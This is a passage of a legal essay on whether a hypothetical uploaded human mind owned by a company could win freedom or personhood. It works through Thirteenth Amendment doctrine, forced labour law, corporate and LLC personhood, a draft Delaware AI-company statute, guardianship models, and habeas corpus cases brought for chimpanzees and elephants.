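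The company would answer that the Thirteenth Amendment was aimed at the ownership of human beings, above all of four million Black Americans, and that a new industry needs a new law. A cautious trial judge would probably agree and follow Tilikum. B would have a serious argument on appeal, but mainly before judges willing to put the amendment's purpose ahead of what its words brought to mind in 1865.

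### Solum's case for an artificial claimant

Solum, a law professor, imagined a lawsuit much like B's, in which an artificial intelligence (AI) sues its owner for emancipation under the Thirteenth Amendment. He considered three objections to giving the AI constitutional rights, the first being that it isn't human.

He replies that our concept of a person comes from a world in which every person we have met was human. Long experience with other intelligent beings could lead us to separate "person" from "human". He says that refusing to protect such beings merely because protecting them would not serve human interests would resemble the attitude of American slave owners. But he admits he does not know how to answer someone who thinks being human is itself the deepest reason for protecting people. B may not have to answer that person, because she can argue that she is human in the respects that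 matter.

The next objection is that an AI would lack something essential, such as a soul, consciousness, feelings or free will. Solum rules out arguments about souls because courts in a society with many religions should not base decisions on a disputed theological premise. On consciousness, he imagines the AI testifying at trial that it is conscious, while the owner's lawyer calls it a zombie that only acts as if it were aware. The AI's lawyer replies that nobody can directly observe another person's consciousness either.

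In 1992, he guessed that jurors would be more willing to believe the AI if the AIs they met in daily life behaved as only conscious beings do. Jurors who use chatbots every day might instead have learned that a program can talk fluently about its feelings without having any.

Solum accepts that behaviour could mislead, since a better science of the mind might show that a program was only imitating consciousness. He would find the case very strong if the AI behaved in the right way and the processes producing that behaviour were relatively similar to those of the human mind. This helps an upload more than the AIs he had in mind, because an accurate emulation would meet both conditions.

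In discussing free will, Solum imagines an AI fitted with a controller that has a big red button marked "Obey". If someone put such a device in a human brain, he says, we would conclude that the victim had lost an important capacity, not that all humans had stopped being persons. The company's power to edit B is much like that button, so the mere fact that the company could override her will is no reason to deny that she is a person.

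The last objection Solum considers is that an AI ought to be property because people made it. The argument comes from John Locke, who held that people own their labour and therefore what they produce with it. Solum notes that the same reasoning would make children the property of their parents. Locke avoided this result by saying that God, not the father, gives a child life. That answer is not available for a machine, but Solum thinks we would reject the ownership of children even if we believed that parents literally made them.

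Children are natural and AIs are artificial, but that difference does not justify owning AIs either. Solum imagines scientists building an exact duplicate of a human being from raw chemicals. That person would have been manufactured but would still not be a slave. He concludes that the argument from property adds nothing, because deciding that an AI is a person already means deciding that nobody should own it. The argument is even weaker in B's case, because although the company made the scan and the program, much of what makes her mind distinctive came from Ruth's life.

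The argument also has an economic version, in which nobody would pay to create such minds if they could not own them. Solum answers that most people would reject slavery for humans even if it made the slaves better off, and that we might have a duty not to bring AIs into the world as slaves. He adds that even if all these arguments failed and AIs began as property, owners can free slaves, and slaves can have some constitutional rights. History supports him on the first point, since the amendment freed people whose owners had good title to them under state law.

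### Should protection depend on understanding duties?

Another proposal would make protection depend on a claimant's abilities instead of its species. It starts from the punishment clause that Miller used against the orcas. Under this proposal, because the amendment lets a court sentence a convicted person to forced labour, it protects beings who could be subject to such a sentence. The claimant would have to understand what it means to give up its labour and be able to do so voluntarily. It would also have to understand a court-imposed duty to work, and a court would need a practical way to enforce that duty.

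Orcas would probably fail this test. B would pass easily, since she remembers living under the law and knows what a contract and a prison sentence are. A court could enforce its orders through whoever controlled her servers. The test also gives judges something to examine other than biology.

But a newborn baby understands none of this, and no one may enslave a baby. Solum similarly observes that infants and people with severe mental illness have constitutional rights without the usual legal liabilities. He acknowledges the possible reply that they have these rights only because they are human. In that case the test would apply only to non-humans, who would have to pass it to get the protection that humans have from birth. The amendment's wording does not support this distinction.

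Making protection depend on understanding would also expose an upload to a danger that an infant does not face. The company could edit B until she no longer understood, and she would then lose her right to complain of the injury. The abilities in the proposal would therefore work better as one way to qualify for protection than as a condition every claimant has to meet.

### Whether a threat of deletion is coercion

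Even if B counts as a person, she must show that her service is involuntary. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), which involved Robert Fulmer and Louis Molitoris, two men with intellectual disabilities who worked on a Michigan dairy farm. They were in their sixties, with IQs of 67 and 60. They worked seven days a week, often 17 hours a day, at first for $15 a week and later for nothing. The Kozminski family, who ran the farm, abused them, kept them from their relatives, and brought them back when they left. One of the Kozminskis threatened to send Molitoris to an institution.

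Prosecutors argued that the family had used force and threats and had also "brainwashed" the men. The trial judge told jurors that they could consider any means of compulsion strong enough to make such victims believe they had no choice, and the jury convicted. The Supreme Court found the judge's instruction too broad. It held that a criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant forced the victim to work by physical restraint, physical injury or legal coercion, or by threatening one of these.

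The judges feared that a rule against psychological pressure would criminalize much everyday conduct and make guilt depend on the victim's state of mind. They ordered a new trial instead of an acquittal because there was enough evidence of physical or legal coercion to support a conviction. They also said the men's vulnerabilities could help show whether a threat had been strong enough to compel them. The men's disabilities did not weaken their right to protection, which is another difficulty for a test based on understanding.

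In *United States v. Kozminski*, Justice Brennan agreed that the convictions could not stand but rejected the majority's definition of involuntary servitude. His separate opinion pointed out that the amendment bans involuntary servitude without limiting the ban to particular methods. He quoted an earlier decision's statement that the amendment "denounces a status or condition", however someone brings it about.

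Under the majority's rule, the company would argue that a program has no body to injure and that deleting a file restrains nobody. This argument is hard to maintain once a court has accepted B as a person. Deleting her would end her existence, so threatening to delete her would be threatening to kill her. Pausing her would resemble physical restraint, since it stops her from doing anything and the hardware that holds her is physical.

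Still, the Kozminski judges read the criminal statutes narrowly, in part to give defendants fair warning, and a judge might hesitate to call the erasure of data a "physical injury". The company might also never threaten B, who would already know what it could do to her. Prosecutors would then have to show that it used her fear to make her work.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Congress later passed the federal forced labour statute in response to Kozminski, to cover more kinds of coercion. The U.S. Code's *Forced labor* (2020) makes it a crime to knowingly provide or obtain a person's labour through force, restraint, serious harm, abuse of the law, or threats of any of these. It also covers schemes meant to make the victim fear the consequences of refusing.

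The U.S. Code (2024) defines "serious harm" as "any harm, whether physical or nonphysical", including psychological and financial harm, that is serious enough to compel a reasonable person of the same background and in the same circumstances to work. For B, the reasonable person would be an upload who knows that the host can erase her in a second. A threat to delete B would almost certainly qualify. So would a threat to delete instance A if B refused to work, provided that A is also a person, because the statute includes harm to "another person". When the company leases B out, it provides her labour and the client obtains it, although a client who thought B was ordinary software would not be acting knowingly.

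The statute still protects only the labour "of a person". Under a 2002 federal law, the words "person" and "human being" in acts of Congress include every infant of the species *Homo sapiens* who is born alive. The company could cite this as evidence that Congress thinks of persons as members of a species. But "include" does not mean "include only", and Congress was making sure that no newborn was left out.

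Ruth's signature would not make B's work voluntary either. In Bailey v. Alabama (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law that in effect made it a crime for workers to leave jobs they had agreed to do. People may work off a debt under a contract, but the law must leave them free to stop, and B cannot stop. The Court has allowed a few exceptions, including military service, compulsory road work and, in 1897, contracts that bound sailors to their ships. These rested on public duties or very old legal custom, neither of which applies to a software company.

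### Whether Congress could protect uploads

Congress need not wait for a court to decide that B is human, because the amendment's second section gives it power to enforce the ban by "appropriate legislation". The Supreme Court has long accepted that this power extends to the "badges and incidents" of slavery, the burdens that came with being a slave. In the Civil Rights Cases of 1883, it listed compulsory service for another's benefit, restrictions on movement, inability to own property or make contracts, and inability to go to court or testify against a white person. Apart from the reference to race, B has all of these burdens.

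The same judgment gave Congress little room to use the power. It held that hotels and theatres did not impose a badge of slavery by turning away Black customers, and struck down a law against the practice. The Court changed course in Jones v. Alfred H. Mayer Co. (1968), which upheld a ban on racial discrimination by private sellers of property. It said Congress may "rationally" determine what the badges and incidents of slavery are. The *Thirteenth Amendment* chapter explains that it is unclear how far this power reaches beyond race. When Congress relied on the amendment to pass a hate crimes law in 2009, government lawyers defended applying the law to religions and national origins that people would have considered races in 1865.

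Jones may not support an upload statute, because it lets Congress decide which burdens are too much like slavery but does not clearly let Congress decide who can be a slave. If the amendment protects only humans and a court holds that B is not human, it would be hard to describe a law freeing her as enforcing the amendment. Supporters could argue that a trade in copied human minds would also threaten living people, for instance by giving companies a reason to pressure dying people to sign contracts like Ruth's. A court might accept that argument as rational, but doing so would go well beyond anything the Supreme Court has approved.

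Congress could more safely rely on its power to regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court relied on that power in 1964 to uphold a ban on racial discrimination by hotels and restaurants serving interstate travellers. Companies that lease uploads to clients across the country engage in interstate commerce, so Congress could forbid the leases without deciding whether B is a person. But a later Congress could repeal such a law. Senator Lyman Trumbull raised the same problem in 1864, arguing that only a constitutional amendment could stop future majorities from bringing slavery back.

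## Personhood on the corporate model

B's lawyers have had to argue that she is human, or close enough to human for an old legal text to cover her. They could instead ask a legislature to give her the kind of personhood that corporations have, which has never required being human. This would help B less than it might seem, because corporations can be owned even though they are legal persons.

### What a corporation gets

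The founders of a corporation file a short certificate with a government office, typically giving its name and address and naming someone to accept legal papers for it. The corporation becomes a legal person when the filing takes effect. In 1819 the U.S. Supreme Court described a corporation as an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law".

A corporation can own property, make contracts and sue, and it can outlive everyone who founded it. Its debts are its own, so its creditors normally cannot pursue the shareholders. American corporations also have some constitutional rights. The Supreme Court held in 1906 that the Constitution protects them from unreasonable searches, although they cannot withhold documents to avoid self-incrimination. In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), the Court upheld their right to spend money on political speech. In 2014, it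 let a family-owned company claim protection under a federal religious freedom statute.

B could use much of this. If she could own money and make contracts, she could demand wages, hire a lawyer and rent a server elsewhere. She would also be free of several of the badges and incidents of slavery.

A corporation cannot vote, and it has no body to imprison, so a right to liberty would be meaningless for it. A court can dissolve it and, if the people behind it use it for fraud, can also "pierce the corporate veil", which means ignoring the corporation and holding those people liable.

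### A person with shareholders

A corporation owns its factory, and shareholders own the corporation's shares. Anyone who buys enough shares can replace the directors, change the business, merge the corporation into another or wind it up. After a merger, one of the two legal persons usually no longer exists, and nobody thinks of this as a killing. Shareholders own only their shares and not the corporation itself, as lawyers sometimes point out, but this makes little difference when one shareholder holds all the shares.

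Suppose a new law let the company incorporate B. The company would file the certificate for Ruth B Inc., issue all the shares to itself, and lease B to the same client through the new corporation. Ruth B Inc. could own property, but directors chosen by the company would control it. The company could sell the shares to another host. If B's work harmed someone, the company could argue that Ruth B Inc. was responsible and had no money.

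Some juridical persons, such as cities and many charities and universities, have no shareholders to own them. A legislature could give B this form and prohibit anyone from holding shares in her, which would be an improvement. But a charity needs a board to act for it, and a government can close it down. Personhood alone would also not protect B, because her protection would come from the ban on shares and whatever rules bound the board.

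### Slaves who ran businesses

Roman law let slaves do much of what a corporation does while they remained property. As Alexander and colleagues recount, every human being was a *homo*, a being with a will, but only some had *persona* and *caput*, roughly legal status and capacity. A slave was both a *homo* and a *res*, a thing. As Roman business grew more complicated, slaves gained some of their owners' legal powers so they could buy property and run businesses on their owners' behalf. Under early Roman law nobody could sue the slave, which was a problem for owners who wanted to stay out of the business.

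Alexander and colleagues suggest that attempts to sort out this confusion may have helped end slavery. That seems doubtful, since Romans lived with the arrangement for centuries.

The fund that a slave managed, called the *peculium*, legally belonged to the owner, but the slave could trade with it. Creditors' claims against the owner were generally limited to the fund's value. According to Chesterman, the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has called the *peculium* a sort of "proto-limited liability company", and both Pagallo and Andrew Katz have used it as an analogy for AI. Chesterman replies that a basis in long-discarded slave law does little to recommend the analogy.

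B's host could likewise give her a budget, let her negotiate with suppliers and put her in charge of a department, and she would be as much its property as before. Some Roman slaves bought their freedom with the *peculium*, but they generally needed the owner's agreement.

### Rights that came from the members

Corporations have won constitutional rights without having minds, but the law professor Adam Winkler's history *We the Corporations* makes it much less likely that they are a precedent for anyone else who isn't human. Winkler found that the Supreme Court has only occasionally relied on corporate personhood. More often, it has let a corporation assert rights that its members already had. In *Citizens United*, for example, the Court objected that the law penalised "associations of citizens" for taking the corporate form.

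The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe concludes from this history that corporations are a poor analogy for digital minds, which generally have no shareholders whose rights they could assert. If so, making digital minds legal persons for commercial convenience would probably not help them gain legal protection. O'Keefe thinks the protection of animals is a better comparison.

The people whose rights a corporation asserts are usually alive, and they keep those rights and use the corporation to exercise them. Ruth is dead, and most of her personal rights ended when she died, so the fact that she once had rights may not make her upload an exception.

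If the scan had left Ruth alive, the comparison with corporations would fit better but might help B even less. B would be asserting Ruth's rights, such as Ruth's freedom to speak through her emulation, and Ruth could presumably tell B what to say. B needs rights she can use against anyone, including Ruth. If B is Ruth, she already has such rights and doesn't need to derive them from someone else. If she is somebody new, her origin may be evidence of what sort of being she is, but the corporate cases don't explain why Ruth's rights should pass to her.

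Winkler's pattern would suit a different group well, namely people who have signed up for brain preservation. They are alive and have a strong interest in how hosts treat uploads. They could form an association that goes to court to defend that interest, for instance by enforcing its members' contracts. B might benefit if their contracts were like hers, though the case would be about the members.

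### Fictional and non-fictional persons

Alexander and colleagues call juridical persons fictional and natural persons non-fictional. "Fictional" here comes from a Latin word for making and does not mean imaginary; corporations are as real as money. The authors insist that juridical personhood is not a step towards natural personhood, and that adding rights would never turn a corporation into somebody like B.

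One of their reasons is that incorporating a being does not change the being. They imagine a grandfather who runs an art supply business. If a court dissolved the business, the grandfather would still exist. Incorporating an AI system would likewise create a second entity beside it. The grandfather has the legal power to run his business, but the AI system would still be an object, so it could not legally control the corporation set up in its name. B would have the same problem with Ruth B Inc.

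Another reason is that the rights of fictional persons last only as long as they serve public policy. Alexander and colleagues contrast them with fundamental human rights, which they describe as non-derogable, meaning governments cannot suspend them. They overstate this a little by including liberty, which the main human rights treaties allow governments to restrict in an emergency. But the contrast holds for freedom from slavery, the right B most needs.

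In Ruth's case, the corporate model has the advantage that legislators can stipulate where one fictional person ends and another begins. The paper points out that this boundary is hard to draw between AI systems, since a system can run across many servers and its makers keep updating it. Legislators could create one legal person for A, B and C together, or three, without deciding which of them is Ruth.

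Alexander and colleagues would keep treating most future AI systems as objects, as the law now treats software, but they tentatively prefer non-fictional personhood for a few very humanlike systems. Their argument does not assume that these systems will be conscious. They expect people to want to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free, and they think the law will be contradictory if it allows these things while classifying robots as objects. Corporate personhood would not help, since people do not seek relationships such as marriage with corporations.

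Under the paper's proposal, an official would register an AI system and issue it an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate. The procedure is quite ordinary, but choosing who qualifies is hard. The paper compares this choice to the 1951 Refugee Convention, whose drafters disagreed deeply about what a refugee was but still produced a definition officials could apply. It also reports near consensus that a being is a person if it is both sentient and able to act on moral reasons. An accurate emulation of Ruth would have a good claim to meet both conditions.

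Although the paper's argument is not based on uploads, most of it applies to B. Its view of pausing fits her case poorly. The paper suggests that someone could switch an AI system off for a long time without violating its right to continued existence, and counts this as a safety advantage. But pausing is one of the main ways the company controls B. If her right to exist allowed the company to keep her switched off for a century, it would give her little protection.

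Other writers would grant neither kind of personhood, at least for now. Chesterman accepts that law sometimes creates persons because doing so is useful and sometimes recognises them because they matter morally, but he thinks AI currently qualifies on neither ground. A court can find the human beings behind a corporation's decisions. An AI "person" with no assets could take the blame while its makers kept the profits. Commerce does not require AI personhood either, since American law already gives effect to contracts that software makes for its users. On moral worth, he sees no evidence that any existing system is conscious.

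Many specialists share the worry about blame. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. A year later, 285 political leaders, researchers and other experts objected in an open letter. More recent official reports have moved away from the idea.

An upload would weaken only part of this case. A host could use B to avoid liability as easily as any other program, so if she became liable for her own work, the law would have to keep the host liable too. The evidence about her mind would be much better, because she would have the organisation of a human brain as well as the ability to converse like a human. Chesterman himself would reopen the question for a system that showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest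 (2024), a former federal judge, argues that if we cannot tell whether an AI is sentient, "the ethical tie" should go to the AI.

### A company run by software

B may not have time to wait for a legislature to act. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already lets software run a company with no human owner. The method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, a business whose owners are called members and whose internal rules come mostly from a private operating agreement.

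A human sets up an LLC as its only member and signs an agreement that the LLC will do whatever a certain program decides. The human then withdraws. If the LLC survives, it is a legal person with no members, and the program makes its decisions.

Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, examined the LLC laws of New York and other states and concluded that this would not work. A company without members is an obvious target for rules that wind up abandoned businesses. Bayern has a second version that avoids this problem. The human sets up two LLCs under the same sort of agreement, makes each the sole member of the other, and then leaves both, so each company has a member but no human belongs to either. Scherer agrees that a program could effectively control an LLC.

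Suppose a sympathetic client did this for B. The LLC could open a bank account, rent servers and hire a lawyer on her instructions. It could also offer to buy the emulation software from the company. If the company accepted, B would belong to a business that she controlled, much like a Roman slave who bought himself out. None of the commercial arrangements could do more for her than this.

This plan works only if B is lucky enough to have a human ally outside the company, some money, and an owner willing to sell. The program's decisions would also control the LLC, so anyone able to edit B could take over the LLC. The agreement would have to specify B carefully, because A and C could both claim to be the emulation of Ruth. If the company refused to sell, the LLC would probably have no right to sue for B's freedom, because it could sue only over its own property and contracts, and B would not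 be part of either.

Ruth might have done better to set up a company or a trust before she died, to own her scan and pay for hosting. B would still be property, but the owner would have instructions from Ruth.

### The Delaware proposal

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, may recognise a new kind of business called an artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage from day to day. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that autonomous software will do business anyway, and that a recognisable legal form would give injured people somebody to sue. Both have a stake in the plan, since Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the partnership that is developing it, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

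The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated 2 June 2026, would allow an AIC to sue, hold property and make contracts. Each AIC would have one member, who would supply the capital, receive the profits and usually not be liable for the AIC's debts. The scheme would be a supervised trial lasting 30 months, and no single test could run longer than 24 months.

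In this plan, the company is the legal person and the software is only its manager. The company that runs B could make her the manager of an AIC, become the AIC's member itself, and keep nearly all its present power over her. The draft lets the member change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training" without amending the operating agreement, unless the agreement's summary of the agent becomes incorrect. Applicants to the trial must swear that they can terminate the agent. The operating agreement binds the agent whether or not the agent has signed it. The member owes its duties of loyalty and care to the AIC rather than to the agent.

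B could not become the member herself. A member must be an individual or one of several kinds of Delaware business, and the drafters define an individual as "a living human being". They also prohibit one AIC from being the member of another, which rules out Bayern's circular arrangement among AICs. B might not qualify as an AI agent either, because the definition describes software pursuing "specific, predetermined goals", and she has goals of her own.

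Her lawyers would notice that the draft's definition of "person" includes an AI agent when the word refers to the manager. This looks like a drafting convenience that lets rules about what a person knows or signs apply to software. A court would be unlikely to read more into it.

The record-keeping might help her more, because the manager must document every action in a signed record that state officials can demand to see. If B wrote there that she wanted to leave, someone outside the company might eventually read it. But the records that officials obtain would be exempt from public disclosure, and the company could edit B before she wrote anything.

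None of this is law yet. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November 2026 that nobody had introduced the draft in the General Assembly. Jenkins (2026) wrote in July that it would probably be introduced in 2027, and that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts it would protect owners from liability as intended. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reported that James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October asking for documents.

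### A river with guardians

New Zealand has used legal personhood to replace ownership. Many Māori regard the Whanganui River as a living being that nobody can own. In 2017 Parliament gave the river legal personhood and provided for people to act on its behalf, including by going to court to protect it.

Alexander and colleagues think that the legal person is an organisation of human beings, with representatives of the Māori and the government, and that the physical river is still an object, though news reports often describe it as having become a person. On their account, the arrangement works because the river, which has no desire to be free, does not need to be a person itself.

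A similar law for B would appoint guardians who were independent of the company and owed their duties to her. They could ask a court to stop a deletion, object to an edit or demand that the company move her to another host. They could also act while B was paused and unable to act for herself. She would have no such protection under the LLC or the AIC. If the law also declared that nobody could own an upload, as the Māori believe of the river, guardianship would bring her much closer to freedom.

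Guardianship is harder to apply to B than to a river because B can disagree with her guardians. She might want to keep a job that they thought degrading, or refuse a transfer that they had negotiated. Alexander and colleagues consider a rule that would make guardians listen to an AI system, but object that the law does not treat an object's words as speech. A statute could probably solve this by requiring the guardians to follow B's stated wishes unless there was evidence that someone had tampered with her. But once the law requires people to obey B's decisions about her own life, it is hard to see why it should still classify her as an object.

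### Muzyka's options for an emulated human

*The Right to be Uploaded* (Muzyka, 2013) sets out several legal statuses an emulated human might have. The first is property, which would let owners pause, rewind and erase an upload as they liked. A variation would treat uploads like human remains, with rules against desecration. Muzyka imagines a family that keeps a dead relative in something like an urn and switches the relative on for birthdays and holidays. The law would protect the family's feelings, but the upload might go mad.

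An upload could also have some rights without being a person. Muzyka compares this to the treatment of livestock. The law would prohibit harmful alterations and regulate when and how an owner could dispose of an upload, but the owner could still put it to work, perhaps in places too dangerous for people with bodies. B would be protected from the worst edits but could not leave. Muzyka thinks lawmakers could plausibly choose this arrangement, because lawyers tend to associate being human with having a body and human parents.

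The remaining option is full human personhood. Muzyka argues that someone with an artificial brain should still count as human, just as someone with an artificial arm does. If the upload is the same person as the original, it keeps the original's property and debts, and there is nothing to inherit. B would welcome this result, but Ruth's heirs, who have a death certificate, would object. A, B and C would also have to share one house.

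Muzyka has another version for cases where the original is still alive. It would treat the upload as an adult descendant, with a new first name, the family surname, full personhood from the start and no claim to the original's patents, copyrights or board seats. This version may suit B better than it suits those cases, because she would not have to overturn the death certificate or prove that she, rather than A or C, is Ruth. The heirs would lose nothing, so they might testify for her.

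## What animal cases show about courts and new claimants

None of Muzyka's options would help B until a legislature adopted it. A petition for habeas corpus could get her case before a judge much sooner. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American animal rights group, has filed such petitions for chimpanzees and elephants since 2013. American courts have so far denied every one they have ruled on, but several of their reasons apply much less well to an upload than to an elephant.

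### James Somerset's case

Habeas corpus starts with a petition, which someone else can file if the prisoner can't. If the petition looks sound, the judge orders the custodian to justify the detention, and a custodian who can't must release the prisoner. The judge can issue this order to private custodians as well as governments.

The best-known use of habeas corpus against slavery was in Somerset v Stewart (1772). Charles Stewart, a customs official, had bought James Somerset in Virginia and brought him to England, where Somerset left him in 1771. Stewart had him seized and chained on a ship bound for Jamaica, where the captain was to sell him. Somerset's godparents petitioned for the writ, and the captain had to bring Somerset to court.

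Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, called slavery "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law", meaning law that somebody has laid down. He found no English law that let a master seize a slave and send him abroad for sale, so he released Somerset. The ruling did not affect slavery in the colonies, because colonial laws supported it. Eighty years later, a New York judge used the same writ, habeas corpus, to free eight people whom a Virginia couple were taking through the state to Texas.

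Mansfield asked what law allowed Stewart to hold Somerset, without first asking whether Somerset was a legal person. B would want a judge to approach her case the same way. The company would point to its title to the software, and she could reply that a law about owning programs doesn't authorise anyone to hold a person.

Animal advocates chose habeas corpus largely because it had freed people whom the law treated as property. Ownership alone therefore could not defeat a petition. In some states judges also decide how far the writ extends, so the advocates would not need a new statute.

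### Tommy and the argument from duties

In 2014 an appeals court refused habeas corpus to Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owner kept him in a cage in upstate New York. The judges reasoned that society gives its members rights in return for accepting responsibilities, and that a chimpanzee cannot take on legal duties or answer for breaking them. The decision was unanimous and cited two articles by the law professor Richard Cupp, as Cupp (2022) noted in a brief opposing a later petition.

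The group tried again for Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko, and lost again. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, declined to hear the case in 2018. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with the outcome but criticised the argument from duties. Infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties either, he wrote, yet nobody thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus for them. As with Solum's similar point about infants, the obvious reply is that these people are human, but that makes species the test instead of duties.

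### Happy

Happy, an Asian elephant, had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years when the Court of Appeals ruled on her case in 2022. Her earlier companions had died, and the zoo housed her apart from its only other elephant because the two did not get along. In 2006 she recognised herself in a mirror, which few animals can do. Her lawyers wanted the court to move her to a sanctuary, but they did not claim that the zoo had broken any welfare law.

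According to Wills's *Case Commentary Nonhuman Rights Project Inc. v Breheny* (2023), the trial judge found the arguments for moving Happy "extremely persuasive" but was bound by earlier rulings. The Court of Appeals then refused the petition by five votes to two. In *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*, Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote for the majority that the writ protects human beings "because they are humans", which would make any evidence about an elephant's intelligence irrelevant.

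DiFiore also relied on the argument from duties. She added that Happy's lawyers were asking only for a different confinement, which implied that even they did not think Happy had a right to liberty. DiFiore warned that a ruling for Happy would threaten farming, medical research and pet ownership, so any such change should come from the legislature.

Judge Rowan Wilson began his dissent with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from central Africa whom the same zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906. Wilson thought it did not matter whether an elephant is a person. Judges had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people who had no legal rights, and to remove wives and children from men who had lawful authority over them. He would have let a trial court weigh Happy's interest in leaving against the value of keeping her there. Judge Jenny Rivera, who also dissented, based the right to liberty on autonomy,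 the capacity to direct one's own life.

DiFiore called the comparison with enslaved people "odious". It also has a legal weakness. The people freed in those cases were human, and the courts only had to look past a status that others had forced on them, so the cases don't show that the writ can extend to another species. B's use of them would be less strained, since she claims to be a human being whom the law has misclassified.

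*New York's High Court Rejects a Habeas Corpus Petition* (2022), a Verdict commentary on the decision, calls the majority's reasoning "largely circular" but suggests that the two dissents could mark a turning point. So far the dissents have not persuaded another court.

### Colorado and Hawaii

In January 2025 Colorado's highest court rejected a petition for five elderly African elephants, Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. Smithsonian magazine's *Elephants Aren't People and Can't Sue to Leave a Zoo* reports that the vote was 6-0. Seven biologists had given evidence that elephants in general are self-aware, are aware of death, and communicate using dozens of calls and more than 300 gestures and other signals. The petition failed even though the trial judge, who had to treat its claims as true at that stage, accepted that the elephants would be better off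 in a sanctuary.

In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society*, Justice Berkenkotter (2025) explained that a statute governs habeas corpus in Colorado and offers it to "any person". The justices took this to mean only human beings, so an animal does not qualify, however sophisticated it is. They relied partly on the state's general definition of "person", an odd choice because it includes corporations and any "other legal entity". The dictionaries they cited support their reading better. They also said they would have refused relief even without the statute, partly because no American court had ever recognised an animal as a person.

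The trial judge had also reasoned that the Nonhuman Rights Project had not shown it was better placed than the zoo to speak for the elephants. B could avoid this problem by signing her own petition, if she could get it to a court without the company stopping her.

Hawaii's highest court may be next to rule. In January 2026, a state appeals court held that two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, Mari and Vaigai, are not "persons" under the state's habeas statute, according to the legal blog post *Hawaii court of appeals elephants are not persons* (2026). The highest court agreed in June to review the decision. Fahey, by then a former judge, filed *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026) supporting the elephants. *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants* (Ladao, 2026) reported on the arguments in November, and the court had not announced a decision by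 early December.

### Cecilia and Estrellita

Courts in Latin America have been more willing to recognise that animals have rights. Cecilia was a chimpanzee who lived alone in a concrete enclosure at the zoo in Mendoza, Argentina, after her companions died. In November 2016 Judge María Alejandra Mauricio granted a habeas petition for her, declared her a "non-human legal person", and ordered the zoo to send her to a sanctuary in Brazil. Cecilia moved there the following year.

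Mauricio said she was not giving chimpanzees the rights of human beings. She relied partly on the public's constitutional right to a healthy environment, and reasoned that chimpanzees are living, sentient beings with rights suited to their species. She ordered only Cecilia moved. She urged the provincial legislature to give officials the legal means to end the poor conditions in which the zoo confined other animals, including elephants, lions and bears. As a trial judge, she could not bind other courts.

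The case of Estrellita, a woolly monkey in Ecuador, produced a broader ruling. Ana Burbano, a librarian, had kept the monkey at home for 18 years. In 2019 officials seized Estrellita because keeping a wild animal was illegal, and took her to a zoo, where she died within a month. Burbano, unaware that Estrellita had died, petitioned for habeas corpus to get her back.

In January 2022, Ecuador's Constitutional Court ruled by seven votes to two that the rights the constitution gives to nature protect individual wild animals as well as species and ecosystems. The judges found that Burbano and the officials had violated Estrellita's rights. They said habeas corpus could be available for an animal in a suitable case, but that farming and fishing remained lawful. They also ordered the environment ministry to write rules on keeping wild animals and the national ombudsman to draft an animal rights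 bill for the legislature.

B could use the result in Estrellita's case more easily than the reasoning. The company could delete B on the day she filed a petition, and many courts would then dismiss the case because there was nobody left to release. The Ecuadorian judges still decided what the officials had done wrong and ordered changes that could protect others. But they relied on the rights of nature, and B would have difficulty arguing that a program on a company's server is part of nature. Mauricio's reference to living beings causes B a similar problem.

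Such wins can also be short-lived. In his dissent in Happy's case, Wilson cited a 2017 decision by a chamber of Colombia's Supreme Court that granted habeas corpus to a bear named Chucho. Another chamber soon overturned that decision, and in 2020 Colombia's Constitutional Court held that habeas corpus is not available for animals.

### The grounds of refusal applied to B

American judges have given five main reasons for refusing claims brought on behalf of animals: the animal is not human, it cannot bear duties, nobody is really asking for its release, the matter belongs to the legislature, and too many other claims would follow.

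The argument from duties is the easiest for B to answer, because she understands legal duties as well as Ruth did. If she earned money, she could also pay damages. The company might object that she can't be relied on to keep a promise because it could pause her at any moment, but the company would be at fault for that, just as a kidnapper is at fault when the victim misses an appointment.

DiFiore also cited duties when she explained why corporations can be persons but elephants cannot. She said that corporations accept legal duties in exchange for their rights, and that they cannot use habeas corpus because nobody can hold a corporation in custody. Neither point excludes B, because she can bear duties like a corporation and the company can confine her as a zoo confines an elephant.

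The objection that B is not human is much more serious. If the writ protects humans simply because they are human, B gains nothing by proving that she reasons, remembers and suffers as Ruth did. She has to prove that an upload is a human being. DiFiore made that harder to prove by saying that courts should not use habeas corpus to extend personhood "beyond living humans". The company would point to Ruth's death certificate and argue that B is neither living nor human.

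For that remark DiFiore cited Byrn v. New York City Health & Hospitals Corp. (1972), a case about fetuses that gives B a partial answer. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) quotes its statement that legal personality is "not a question of biological or 'natural' correspondence". That would stop the company from winning on biology alone. But the judges in Byrn left it to the legislature to decide who should be a legal person, so B may still face the objection that the decision isn't the court's to make.

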